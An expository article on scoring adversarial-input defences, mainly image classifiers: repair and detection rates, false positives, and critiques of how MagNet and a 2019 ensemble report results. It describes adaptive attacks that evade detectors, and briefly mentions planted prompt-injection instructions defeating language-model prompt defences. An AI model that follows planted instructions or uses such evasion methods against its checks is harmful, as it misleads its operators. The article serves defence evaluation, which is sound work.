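# Scoring defences against adversarial inputs: repair, detection, false positives and the combined success rate

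## What can happen to an input, and how the rates count it

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or harmful output. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image classifier called GoogLeNet and worked out, for every pixel value, which direction of change would increase the classifier's error. They then moved every value a tiny step in that direction. In symbols, the change is

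$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its right label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $J$ the cost that training tries to reduce, and $\epsilon$ the size of the step, here 0.007. No single pixel matters much, but an image has a great many of them and the small effects add up. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 60% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99% confidence, according to Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*. To a person the two pictures look the same.

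The same trick can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a stop sign with stickers or paint that a self-driving car classifies as a yield sign. With language models, the alteration is usually text, such as an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page for the model to follow. A benign input is one that nobody has tampered with.

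Some defences try to classify adversarial inputs correctly. They train the model on such inputs, or they clean each input before it reaches the model, for instance by blurring or rotating an image. Other defences flag the input as adversarial and withhold the answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces the idea of a model that may decline to answer to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, report that researchers turned to detection because correct classification had proved so difficult. Many systems now combine the two approaches, which makes their results harder to count.

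### Eight outcomes

The system either accepts an input and gives an answer, or flags the input and withholds the answer. An answer it gives is either right or wrong, and an answer it withholds would have been either right or wrong. These four outcomes apply to both adversarial and benign inputs, making eight in total. The table labels each one and, for a worked example, gives an invented count out of 1,000 adversarial or 1,000 benign inputs.

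| | Accepted, answer right | Flagged, answer would have been right | Flagged, answer would have been wrong | Accepted, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A1: 700 | A2: 80 | A3: 120 | A4: 100 |
| Benign | B1: 855 | B2: 45 | B3: 15 | B4: 85 |

"Would have been right" refers to the answer that the whole system, including the cleaning step, would return with its detector switched off. An evaluator has to record that answer before the detector suppresses it, or they can't tell which flagged inputs belong in A2 and which in A3.

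The inputs in A1 are called repaired, though they also include inputs on which the attack never worked. The number of inputs in A1 and A2 depends heavily on the model. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, attacked two versions of one image classifier. The version with ordinary training got 0.22% of the adversarial images right, while the version that had trained on adversarial images got 53.58% right. For the second version, a perfect attack detector that flagged every adversarial image would discard more right answers than wrong ones.

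Write A for the total A1 + A2 + A3 + A4. The rates are then simple fractions:

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention success rate (PSR) | A1 / A | 70% |
| Detection success rate (TSR) | A3 / A | 12% |
| Adversarial false-positive rate | A2 / A | 8% |
| Undetected rate | A4 / A | 10% |
| Benign false-positive rate (BFP) | B2 / (B1 + B2) | 5% |

The names PSR and TSR, and the practice of adding them to get a defence success rate (DSR), come from *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019). In the example, the DSR is 82%, which excludes the 80 inputs in A2 even though the system flagged them. A reader who takes the DSR to mean "repaired or flagged" would get 90% from the same counts.

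BFP has a different kind of denominator from the other four rates. It includes only the 900 benign inputs that the system would have answered correctly. The system flags 45 of these, so BFP is 5%. Across all 1,000 benign inputs, it flags 60, or 6%. The gap between the two rates is small here, but it grows as the underlying model gets worse.

BFP also misses one kind of damage. Wei and colleagues tried a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Against the attack that made the classifier label a panda as a gibbon, the filter raised accuracy from 1% to 33%, but it also lowered accuracy on benign images from 69.5% to 61%. A filter used in this way flags nothing, so its BFP is always zero. The harm is that some benign inputs move from B1 to B4, which readers can see only if accuracy on benign inputs is reported alongside BFP.

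A further figure in common use is accuracy on accepted inputs, which for the adversarial thousand is A1 / (A1 + A4), or 87.5%. This one needs care, because the denominator shrinks whenever the system flags more. An experiment by Pang and colleagues shows how far that can go. They gave the classifier with ordinary training an ideal rejection rule, one that consults the true label and so could never exist in deployment. Accuracy under attack went from 0.22% to 100%. But a model that gets 0.22% of its inputs right can reach 100% only by accepting about 0.2% of them. (Pang and colleagues wanted an ideal for a realistic rule to approximate, and for that purpose the figure is fine.)

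### The threshold and its curve

Most detectors compute a suspicion score $s(x)$ for each input and compare it with a threshold $t$. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer, the system returns

$$f(x) \ \text{ if } s(x) \le t, \qquad \text{a flag if } s(x) > t.$$

Some papers, including one by Pang and colleagues, use a certainty score instead. The only difference is that the defence flags inputs that score below the threshold.

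Moving the threshold changes which answers the system withholds, but not the answers themselves. Lowering it moves some adversarial inputs from A1 to A2 and from A4 to A3, and some benign inputs from B1 to B2 and from B4 to B3. The sums A1 + A2 and A3 + A4 don't change, so in the worked example no threshold can raise PSR above 78% or TSR above 22%, and any gain in TSR is likely to lower PSR. A system that flags everything is useless, with a PSR of zero and a TSR of 22%, but it scores 100% on the looser reading, "repaired or flagged".

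Wei and colleagues ran one detector at several thresholds, and their results show the trade-off for benign inputs. The detector compares the model's output probabilities for an image with those for cleaned copies of it, and flags the image when the total difference, which can range from 0 to 2, is too large. It doesn't repair inputs, so PSR is zero at every threshold.

| Threshold | TSR | BFP |
|---|---|---|
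| 1.693 | 80.6% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 84.3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 59% |

The defence in the last row has the best score in the middle column, but it would also refuse more than half of the ordinary images that the model classifies correctly.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual way to show a detector's performance at all its settings. It plots the share of attacks flagged (the true-positive rate) against the share of benign inputs flagged (the false-positive rate) at each threshold. Carlini and Wagner ask for this curve or, failing that, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. They argue that accuracy alone is not enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a benign input and worthless if it flags many. When they rebuilt two published detectors and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, catching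 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of benign images.

The ROC curve also omits part of what a system does if it repairs inputs as well as detecting attacks. Its true-positive rate counts every flagged attack, A2 as well as A3, but gives no credit for attacks the system answers correctly without flagging. The example system flags 200 of the 1,000 attacks and 60 of the 1,000 benign inputs, so its true-positive rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 6%. Those rates would be very poor for a pure detector, but this system flags so few attacks largely because it answers 700 of them correctly.

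Pang and colleagues argue that a system should reject the inputs it would misclassify, whether or not anyone attacked them. By that standard, the example system correctly rejects 120 of the 220 adversarial inputs it would have misclassified (55%) and wrongly rejects 80 of the 780 it would have classified correctly (10%). This seems the better test for a system that does both repair and detection. However, a "true positive" in their tables is a correctly classified input that the system accepts, which is nearly the reverse of the term's meaning in attack detection.

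When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false, which is easy to miss in a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. Suppose one in a thousand inputs in service is adversarial. Out of a million inputs, the example system would flag about 200 attacks and about 60,000 benign inputs, so roughly one alarm in 300 would be real.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The four A counts depend on how the attacker made the adversarial inputs. In a fixed attack (also called static or non-adaptive), the attacker prepares the inputs without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the inputs to get past it.

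Attackers differ in how much they know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its design and training method but doesn't have the trained detector, and one who has full access, including its parameters. For language-model agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights. This attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. Two evaluations can therefore both report results "under adaptive attack" even though their attackers have very different knowledge and access.

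A defence's measured success can depend entirely on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke a detector that Roth and colleagues had proposed the year before. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's internal class scores change. The scores tend to change more for standard adversarial images than for benign ones, so the detector flags large changes, with thresholds set to keep the false-positive rate at a chosen level. Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

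Tramèr and colleagues first made adversarial images whose class scores imitated those of a benign image from another class. Against the simpler version of the detector, which uses one source of noise, detection dropped to 17%. They then adjusted the images so that the imitation survived the noise. Detection dropped to 0%, and every image still fooled the classifier. The attack moved inputs from A3 to A4 but didn't change the benign row, so the operator would still have the same false positives while detecting none of these adversarial images.

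Defences for language models have had similar trouble. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that change the prompt. One marks off the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

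An adaptive evaluation doesn't guarantee that a defence is robust, either. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. An undetected rate is therefore best read as a lower bound, since a better attack may achieve a higher one. Strength matters even among fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that one detector caught 99% of simple attacks, then tried a stronger attack that still took no account of the detector. Against this attack, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of adversarial images and also flagged 28% of benign ones.

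### An answer and an alarm

Whether the 120 flagged inputs in A3 are as useful as 120 repaired ones depends on what the operator can do with a flag. Wei and colleagues regard detection-only defences as passive, and doubt that they suit applications that cannot tolerate interruption, such as self-driving cars and disease diagnosis. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car whose classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to respond properly, and a person may have to step in. They accept that abstaining is often much safer than a wrong decision, but they want evaluations to penalise it.

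Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, consider the same two applications and reach the opposite conclusion. A car that detects an attack on its vision can slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. A clinic that detects a tampered scan should take a new one rather than diagnose from the old one, even if the classifier would have got it right. The two camps differ over the fallback. Taking another scan is easy if the patient is still in the building, and pulling over is safe if there is somewhere to do it.

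Miller and colleagues add that correct classification sometimes helps only the attacker. An attacker may pick an image from a private collection, alter it, submit it and be the only person who receives the result. Detecting the attack would let the operator block the account. Goodfellow grants that refusing to classify an input is better than misclassifying it, but points out that a spammer still gains an advantage from messages that the filter refuses to classify.

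Flags suit malware scanning best, because holding back a suspicious file is already normal practice. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) simulates a scanner that holds back any file it is uncertain about, whether or not the file is an attack. The operator fixes a quota of rejections, for example 400 apps a month, and resets the threshold each month to fit that quota, using the scores from the previous six months.

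If the 1,000 adversarial inputs in the worked example are malicious files, the filter recognises 700 as malware and quarantines another 200, so it stops 900 in total. If they are altered road signs, the car reads 700 correctly, misreads 100, and has to handle the remaining 200 some other way.

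## MagNet: counting flagged and corrected inputs alike

MagNet is a defence for image classifiers that has both a detector and a cleaning step. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) report one figure for the two together, so a car that refuses to read an altered road sign would get the same credit as one that reads it correctly.

### How MagNet works

MagNet leaves the classifier as it is and needs no adversarial images for its own training. Meng and Chen make the common assumption that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel patterns. They call this region the manifold of normal examples. MagNet uses detectors for adversarial images far outside the region and a "reformer" for those just beside it, where the classifier generalises poorly.

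Both are built from autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to copy their input to their output. MagNet's autoencoders train on ordinary images only, so they copy ordinary images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The simpler kind of detector makes use of this. It takes an image $x$, compares it with the autoencoder's copy $ae(x)$, and computes the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \lVert x - ae(x) \rVert_p .$$

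MagNet flags the image if the error is above a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold using only benign images, based on how many false positives they will tolerate on a validation set. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they allow each detector to flag 0.1% of the validation images.

An attack that changes the image very little also leaves little reconstruction error. For CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, Meng and Chen therefore add detectors of a second kind, which run the classifier on both the image and its copy and compare the two sets of class probabilities, $P$ and $Q$. For a benign image they should be nearly the same. For an adversarial one, even a slight change in copying can shift the answer. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

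$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. There is a practical snag. A very confident classifier puts almost all the probability on one class for both pictures, and the difference all but vanishes. Meng and Chen get round this by dividing the classifier's raw class scores by a constant (10 in one detector, 40 in another) before turning them into probabilities, which spreads the probability over more classes.

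MagNet flags an image and gives no answer if any detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, the reformer, also an autoencoder, makes a copy of the image, and the classifier receives that copy instead of the original. The copy is meant to be closer to the normal images and to lose whatever the attacker added. Because the reformer processes every accepted image, it can also damage benign ones.

### The scoring rule

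Meng and Chen set out their rule in Definition 3.5. Let $d(x)$ be the output of the defended system, $g(x)$ the class that a person would give, and $\bot$ a flag. The system makes a correct decision

- on a benign input, if $d(x) = g(x)$;
- on an adversarial input, if $d(x) = g(x)$ or $d(x) = \bot$.

In the notation of the eight outcomes, the score on adversarial inputs is

$$\frac{A1 + A2 + A3}{A} = 1 - \frac{A4}{A},$$

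and the score on benign inputs is B1 divided by all benign inputs. The invented system from the worked example would get 90% under attack and 85.5% on ordinary images. It would seem to work better when somebody is attacking it. The 90% is the looser "repaired or flagged" figure, not the DSR of 82%.

Meng and Chen justify the rule by arguing that the purpose of a defence is to improve results on adversarial inputs, so it isn't enough to ask whether it classifies each input correctly. They also point out that an ordinary classifier has no way to refuse an input. A digit classifier must name a digit even when the picture doesn't contain one. Flagging such a picture is fully correct, because a person would also say that it isn't a digit.

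That argument seems correct for pictures without a digit, but MagNet's tests use digits and photographs changed so slightly that a person still sees the seven or the frog. These images have a right class, and the system doesn't give it when it flags them. For such images, the better case for the rule is about security, since a flagged attack hasn't produced the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) similarly describes the figure as the complement of the attack success rate. The figure is a sound measure of how often attacks fail, but both papers call it "classification accuracy", which a reader will naturally take to mean the share of images that the system classifies correctly.

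### Better under attack than at rest

MagNet lowers the classifier's accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%, a reduction Meng and Chen call small. On the 10,000 test images, that is a net loss of 380 right answers. Some of these images were flagged (B2) and others came out of the reformer with a wrong label (B4), but the paper doesn't give the split. Meng and Chen also measured eight similar reformers on benign images and got accuracies between 88.7% and 89.3%, which allows a rough guess. If the reformer in the main test behaved like those, it lowered accuracy by between one and two points, and flags accounted for the other two or so.

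The scores on adversarial images are very different. The attacks in the table differ in how they search and in which kind of change they keep small. Fast gradient sign is the one-step attack that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, and the iterative attack repeats that step in smaller moves. DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the classifier's label changes. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

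| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Right answers, no defence | MagNet's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, step 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, step 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative, up to 0.010 per pixel | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative, up to 0.025 per pixel | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, overall distance 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative, overall distance 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 4.5% | 93.4% |
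| C&W, small overall distance | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| C&W, small change per pixel | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| C&W, few pixels changed | 0.0% | 77.5% |

In the first row, the system scores 99.9% on tampered images but only 86.8% on untouched ones. Unless tampering somehow makes an image easier to classify, at least part of the difference has to come from flags, which count as correct for tampered images and as errors for untouched ones. The choice of images can't account for all of it. Meng and Chen don't say whether they attacked the whole test set or only the images that the classifier had already got right. If they attacked only the latter, the fair comparison on untouched images would be higher than 86.8%, but it could not exceed 86.8 / 90.6, or 95.8%, which is still below 99.9%.

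The pairs of rows support the same conclusion. When the iterative attack's limit rises from 0.010 to 0.025 per pixel, the undefended classifier's score falls from 28.6% to 11.1%, as expected, but MagNet's rises from 96.0% to 99.9%. Doubling the overall distance has the same effect. Heavily altered images are unlikely to be easier for a reformer to repair than lightly altered ones, but they should be easier for a detector to flag, so the highest scores in the table are probably made up largely of refusals.

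Weak attacks also inflate the score. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign attack with a step of 0.005 lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.8%. MagNet scores 100%, but it can account for at most 3.2 points of that, because the classifier already got the other 96.8% of the images right. If a detector flagged any of those, MagNet rejected an image that would have been classified correctly, and the score counted this as a success. Meng and Chen's own definition requires an adversarial example to fool the classifier, so the images it classified correctly shouldn't be counted.

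Because MagNet's score includes attacked images that never fooled the classifier, a reader can only put bounds on how well it handled those that did. In the iterative attack at an overall distance of 0.25, 81.6% of the images fool the undefended classifier and 18.4% don't. MagNet's score is 76.3%. If that includes all of the harmless images, MagNet handled 57.9 of the 81.6 points, or 71% of the successful attacks. If it includes none of them, MagNet handled 94%. The true figure is probably near the lower end, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine it.

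### The dip between repair and detection

Meng and Chen look more closely at the C&W attack, which has a setting called confidence. At zero, a wrong class only has to score higher than the right one. At higher settings, it has to lead by a set margin, which takes larger changes to the image. They ran the attack on CIFAR-10 at confidence levels from 0 to 100.

At low confidence, the altered image is still close to normal images. Its reconstruction error is small, so the detectors tend to miss it, but the reformer can usually repair it well enough for the classifier to label it correctly. As confidence rises, the reformer fails more often. The detectors eventually catch the altered images, because heavy alteration produces a large reconstruction error. At intermediate confidence, however, an image can be altered too much for repair but too little for detection, so the combined score dips. Meng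 and Chen call this range a window of opportunity for the attacker, though they report a score above 80% even there.

Meng and Chen (2017) plot the curves for no defence, the detector, the reformer and the complete system on one chart in their slides about the same work, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*. The curve for the complete system is high at both ends. The separate curves show that its successes against subtle attacks, at the left-hand end, are mostly right answers, while those against crude attacks, at the right-hand end, are mostly alarms. A reader who saw only the curve for the complete system would think that MagNet did equally well against both.

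The separate curves also hold enough information to work out every count. Let $S$ be the complete system's score, $D$ the share of attacks that the detectors flag, and $R$ the share that the system would answer correctly with its detectors off. Then $S$ is A1 + A2 + A3, $D$ is A2 + A3 and $R$ is A1 + A2, all as shares of A. It follows that

$$\frac{A1}{A} = S - D, \qquad \frac{A3}{A} = S - R, \qquad \frac{A2}{A} = D + R - S .$$

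In the worked example, $S$ is 90%, $D$ is 20% and $R$ is 78%. This gives a PSR of 70%, a TSR of 12% and an adversarial false-positive rate of 8%, as before. The detector curve in MagNet's chart also includes any attack that the bare classifier gets right, but for C&W there are almost none. Meng and Chen therefore measured enough to calculate these rates for this one attack. For the ten attacks in their main results, they report only $S$, which is not enough to work out $D$ or $R$.

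### Later measurements

Lu and colleagues found a deeper dip when they trained their own copy of MagNet. They reported that they could not reproduce the strong published results, although they had the original training parameters. On MNIST, they found a dip at confidence levels between 10 and 20, whereas Meng and Chen had seen none on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, 52% of C&W images at confidence 20 got past the defence, which puts the combined score at 48%, compared with 80% or more in the original paper. Accuracy on benign images fell from 86.91% to 83.33%, a loss of 3.6 points, similar to the 3.8 points Meng and Chen had lost.

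All the scores so far come from fixed attacks. Meng and Chen also tried C&W on a version of MagNet without detectors. When the attack used the same reformer that later cleaned the images, accuracy dropped to almost zero. They then trained eight reformers and had the system pick one at random for each test, so an attacker who prepared for one of them would face it one time in eight. Accuracy recovered to about 81%. They also call this figure "classification accuracy", but without detectors it counts only correctly classified images. It isn't comparable to the 93.7% in the table, which also counts flagged images.

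Meng and Chen acknowledged that their good results might only reflect the weakness of the attacks available at the time. Later that year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported attack success rates against MagNet of 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

Researchers still use MagNet as a baseline, but they don't always score it by its own rule. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) measure how often it correctly labels an image as clean or adversarial. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy ranges from 44.4% to 81.0%, depending on the attack, while guessing would get 50% on an even mix. This measure penalises MagNet for not flagging attacks that its reformer would have repaired, although the system was never meant to flag every attack. Kaul and colleagues also define an "end-to-end accuracy", which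 adds the clean images that the system accepts and classifies correctly to the adversarial images that it blocks. This measure counts a flagged attack as a success, as Meng and Chen did, but it doesn't count an attack that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

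## The 2019 cross-layer ensemble: separate rates and their sum

MagNet's single score does not separate right answers from alarms. Two years later, Wei and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported separate rates for the two and then added them. They tested their defence and several detectors that only raise alarms on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Copies, models and votes

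The defence has two layers. The first makes cleaned copies of the input by rotating it a few degrees, reducing the number of colour levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or averaging similar patches from a wider area. This tends to disrupt the attack more than the picture, because the attack relies on carefully chosen changes to particular pixels and the cleaning treats the whole image alike. No single operation works against every attack. With one of the patch-averaging filters, the classifier got 87% of the images from one C&W attack right but 20% of those from another. Wei and colleagues therefore combine a copy from a 3-by-3 median filter with two rotated copies, one turned 9 degrees one way and the other 6 degrees the opposite way.

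The second layer supplements the attacker's target, a network called MobileNet, with as many as four other classifiers trained on the same task (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3). An adversarial image made for one network often fails to fool another. Across ten attacks, MobileNet classifies at most 21% of the images correctly, while Inception-v3 classifies between 84% and 93% correctly. Wei and colleagues look for a team of models that disagree with each other, which they measure with the kappa statistic. Kappa is 1 when two models always agree and close to 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

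*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first layer with a photograph of a hen. Under five attacks, MobileNet misclassifies the photograph once as a quail, once as a peacock and three times as a cheeseburger. After cleaning, it classifies all three copies as "hen" under four of the attacks. Under the fifth, a C&W attack that changes few pixels, it still classifies one copy as a cheeseburger, but the other two outvote it. The system returns "hen", so this input counts as repaired.

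If the votes conflict too much, the system flags the image. The rule varies within the group's work. Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, flag an image when no class has a majority among the cleaned copies. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) describes a follow-up system that measures how far the predicted probabilities differ and gives an answer only if the difference is small enough.

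### The definitions

Wei and colleagues define PSR and BFP as in the worked example. Their TSR is the share of adversarial inputs that the defence could not repair but correctly flags. Their DSR is the share that are "either repaired or detected", which they also write as PSR + TSR. Their FP, the false-positive rate on adversarial inputs, is the share that the defence flags although it could classify them correctly.

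Chow and colleagues, from the same group, had published the same definitions of PSR, TSR, DSR and FP a few weeks earlier. They also use the name BFP, but for the share of all benign inputs that the defence flags, whether or not the classifier would have got them right. One of their defences flags 6.56% of the benign CIFAR-10 test images, but they put the share it flags despite a correct classification at 3.69%, so a paper could report either figure as "the BFP".

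The abstract and conclusion of the ImageNet paper call BFP a false *negative* rate. In attack detection, a false negative is an attack that the detector misses, so no benign image can be one. The phrase makes sense only if "positive" means an input that the system accepts, as it does in the tables by Pang and colleagues. A reader who applies the usual definition to the abstract would think that the defence misses few attacks, when the figure means that it rejects few benign images.

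Wei and colleagues have a good reason to separate PSR from TSR. They consider detection alone passive, because it cannot keep the model doing its routine job under attack. They also want their defence to leave the model's interface unchanged for users, and an interface that returns a class label has no obvious place for a flag. For both reasons, they value a repaired input more than a flagged one, but adding PSR to TSR gives the two equal weight.

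### Ranking five defences

The ImageNet comparison covers the three-copy ensemble, which repairs and detects, and four detectors that never repair. The first three are the probability-comparing detector described earlier, using the ensemble's three copies and thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.693. The fourth has a threshold of 1.254 and uses different copies: one with fewer colour levels, one with a 2-by-2 median filter and one with patch averaging. The thresholds 0.5 and 1.5 are fixed in advance, while 1.693 and 1.254 are set using adversarial images.

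| Defence | PSR | TSR | DSR | BFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and detection, three copies | 72.7% | 10.8% | 83.5% | 3% |
| Detection only, same copies, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 59% |
| Detection only, same copies, threshold 1.5 | 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 10% |
| Detection only, same copies, threshold 1.693 | 0% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 3.6% |
| Detection only, other copies, threshold 1.254 | 0% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 5.5% |

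The detector with a threshold of 0.5 ranks first by DSR, followed by the detector with a threshold of 1.5 and then the ensemble. The ensemble ranks first by BFP, and those two detectors rank last. Moving from the ensemble to the detector with the highest DSR would stop 131 more attacks per 1,000, but it would also refuse 560 more benign images per 1,000 that the classifier gets right. In most services benign inputs far outnumber attacks, so the additional refusals would exceed the additional attacks stopped by an even wider margin. The user would also lose all 727 right answers that the ensemble gives under attack.

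A fairer comparison is between the ensemble and the detector with the closest BFP, which has a threshold of 1.693. The ensemble has a DSR of 83.5% and a BFP of 3%, close to the detector's 80.6% and 3.6%. The large difference is in PSR, which is 72.7% for the ensemble and zero for the detector. This is the best evidence for the ensemble in the table, but DSR alone shows only a three-point lead.

The table can't support much finer comparisons than that. Every accuracy the paper reports on benign ImageNet images is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that Wei and colleagues used only 200 images. If so, MobileNet classified 139 of them correctly, and a BFP of 3% is about four images. The difference between 3% and 3.6% could then be a single image, but the difference between 59% and 3% is far too large to be due to chance.

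The attacked images may also differ between rows. Wei and colleagues made each attack from 100 images that MobileNet classifies correctly, so each result should be a whole percentage. But the results for the last two detectors include 47.9% and 63.3%, which cannot come from 100 images. Perhaps they used some of the images to choose the thresholds and tested on the rest.

### A benign score among the attacks

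The ensemble's DSR of 83.5% contains a mistake. Wei and colleagues list the ensemble's score for each attack next to this average, starting with 75% for the fast gradient sign attack and 53% for the iterative attack. Elsewhere in the paper, it scores 53% and 64% on those attacks, and Wei and Liu repeat both figures a year later. The 75% is the ensemble's accuracy on benign images. It seems to have been entered in the first attack column, shifting the 53% to the second, and the 64% is missing.

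The error also raises the average. The eight printed scores (75, 53, 90, 92, 89, 93, 87 and 89) have a mean of exactly 83.5%. With the first two corrected to 53 and 64, the mean is 82.1%. The ensemble stays in third place, but 1.4 points of its "defence success" came from images that nobody had attacked. PSR and TSR add up to the uncorrected figure, so at least one of them must be wrong too. Wei and colleagues don't give either rate by attack, so the two rates can't be recomputed.

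The text gives 83.5% as an average over ten attacks, but the list has only eight. The missing two are versions of the iterative attack that aim for a particular wrong class. The ensemble scores 75% and 96% on those, and including them gives an average of 82.8%. Later, the paper reports an average DSR of 79.7% for the same ensemble. This average probably covers twelve attacks, because the averages beside it for two other ensembles match the twelve-attack averages that Liu and colleagues report. A reader could therefore find or work out four averages for the same defence, ranging from 79.7% to 83.5%.

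### Flags that replaced a right answer

The two halves of the DSR definition are inconsistent on A2, the inputs that the system flagged but would have answered correctly. The phrase "either repaired or detected" includes them, so DSR is 90% in the worked example. But TSR counts only the inputs that the defence could not repair, so PSR + TSR excludes A2 and gives 82%. The difference is the false-positive rate on adversarial inputs. Wei and colleagues define that rate but leave it out of their ImageNet comparison, so readers cannot check which version of DSR they used.

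Chow and colleagues do publish it, and their results suggest that the group's TSR includes A2 in practice. Their first layer cleans images with two autoencoders instead of filters. One has learned to remove Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel a little, and the other to remove salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. These are the results for MNIST digits under a C&W attack that keeps the change to each pixel small and aims for the least likely class:

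| Defence | PSR | TSR | DSR | FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian autoencoder alone | 99% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Salt-and-pepper autoencoder alone | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Both, with a vote | 2% | 97% | 99% | 62% |

In the last row, PSR, TSR and FP add up to 161%, so they cannot describe separate groups of images. The 62% FP must overlap with the 97% TSR. By the written definition, TSR should be 97 − 62 = 35%, and DSR should be 37% instead of 99%.

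The last row also shows how misleading an equal DSR can be. The Gaussian autoencoder alone led to the right digit for 99 images out of 100. Adding a second, much worse autoencoder meant that the two had to agree, which they almost never did, so the system's right answers fell from 99 to two while its DSR stayed the same. Chow and colleagues write that the vote's DSR is consistently better than a single autoencoder's. For this attack it is merely equal, and only because DSR counts refusals as much as right answers.

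The 62% raises another problem, because it isn't obvious which answer the system "would have given" when two copies disagree. The Gaussian copy was right for nearly all of the 97 flagged images and the salt-and-pepper copy for almost none, so the number of needless flags could be anywhere from about zero to 97, depending on how the system breaks the tie. An evaluator who reports A2 for a voting system also needs to state the tie-breaking rule.

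This attack is an extreme case, but the effect is also large on average. Across all attacks, the two autoencoders together have a DSR of 86% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10. Excluding the flags that replaced a right answer (32% of attacked images on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10) lowers both rates to 54%.

The ImageNet ensemble's TSR is 10.8%, and another 16.5% of attacks are in neither rate. If TSR includes A2, some of the 10.8% are images that the system could have answered, and all of the 16.5% are wrong answers that got through. If TSR excludes A2, some of the 16.5% are harmless refusals, so fewer attacks got through than the table implies. An operator can therefore conclude only that the system gives wrong answers to at most 16.5% of attacks, before correcting for the misplaced benign score.

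### The detectors' zeros

The rows for detection only follow another rule. Every flag counts towards TSR, and PSR is zero by convention, even if the classifier correctly labels an attacked image that the detector lets through. Compared with PSR + TSR as Wei and colleagues define it, this score adds A2 and leaves out A1. The system in the worked example would have a PSR of zero and a TSR of 20%, so its DSR would fall from 82% to 20% with no change in its behaviour.

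In the ImageNet table, this makes little difference to the detectors' scores. The only answer a detector with no repair step can return is MobileNet's own. MobileNet gets an average of 1.4% of the images right across the eight attacks, so A1 and A2 together cannot exceed that average.

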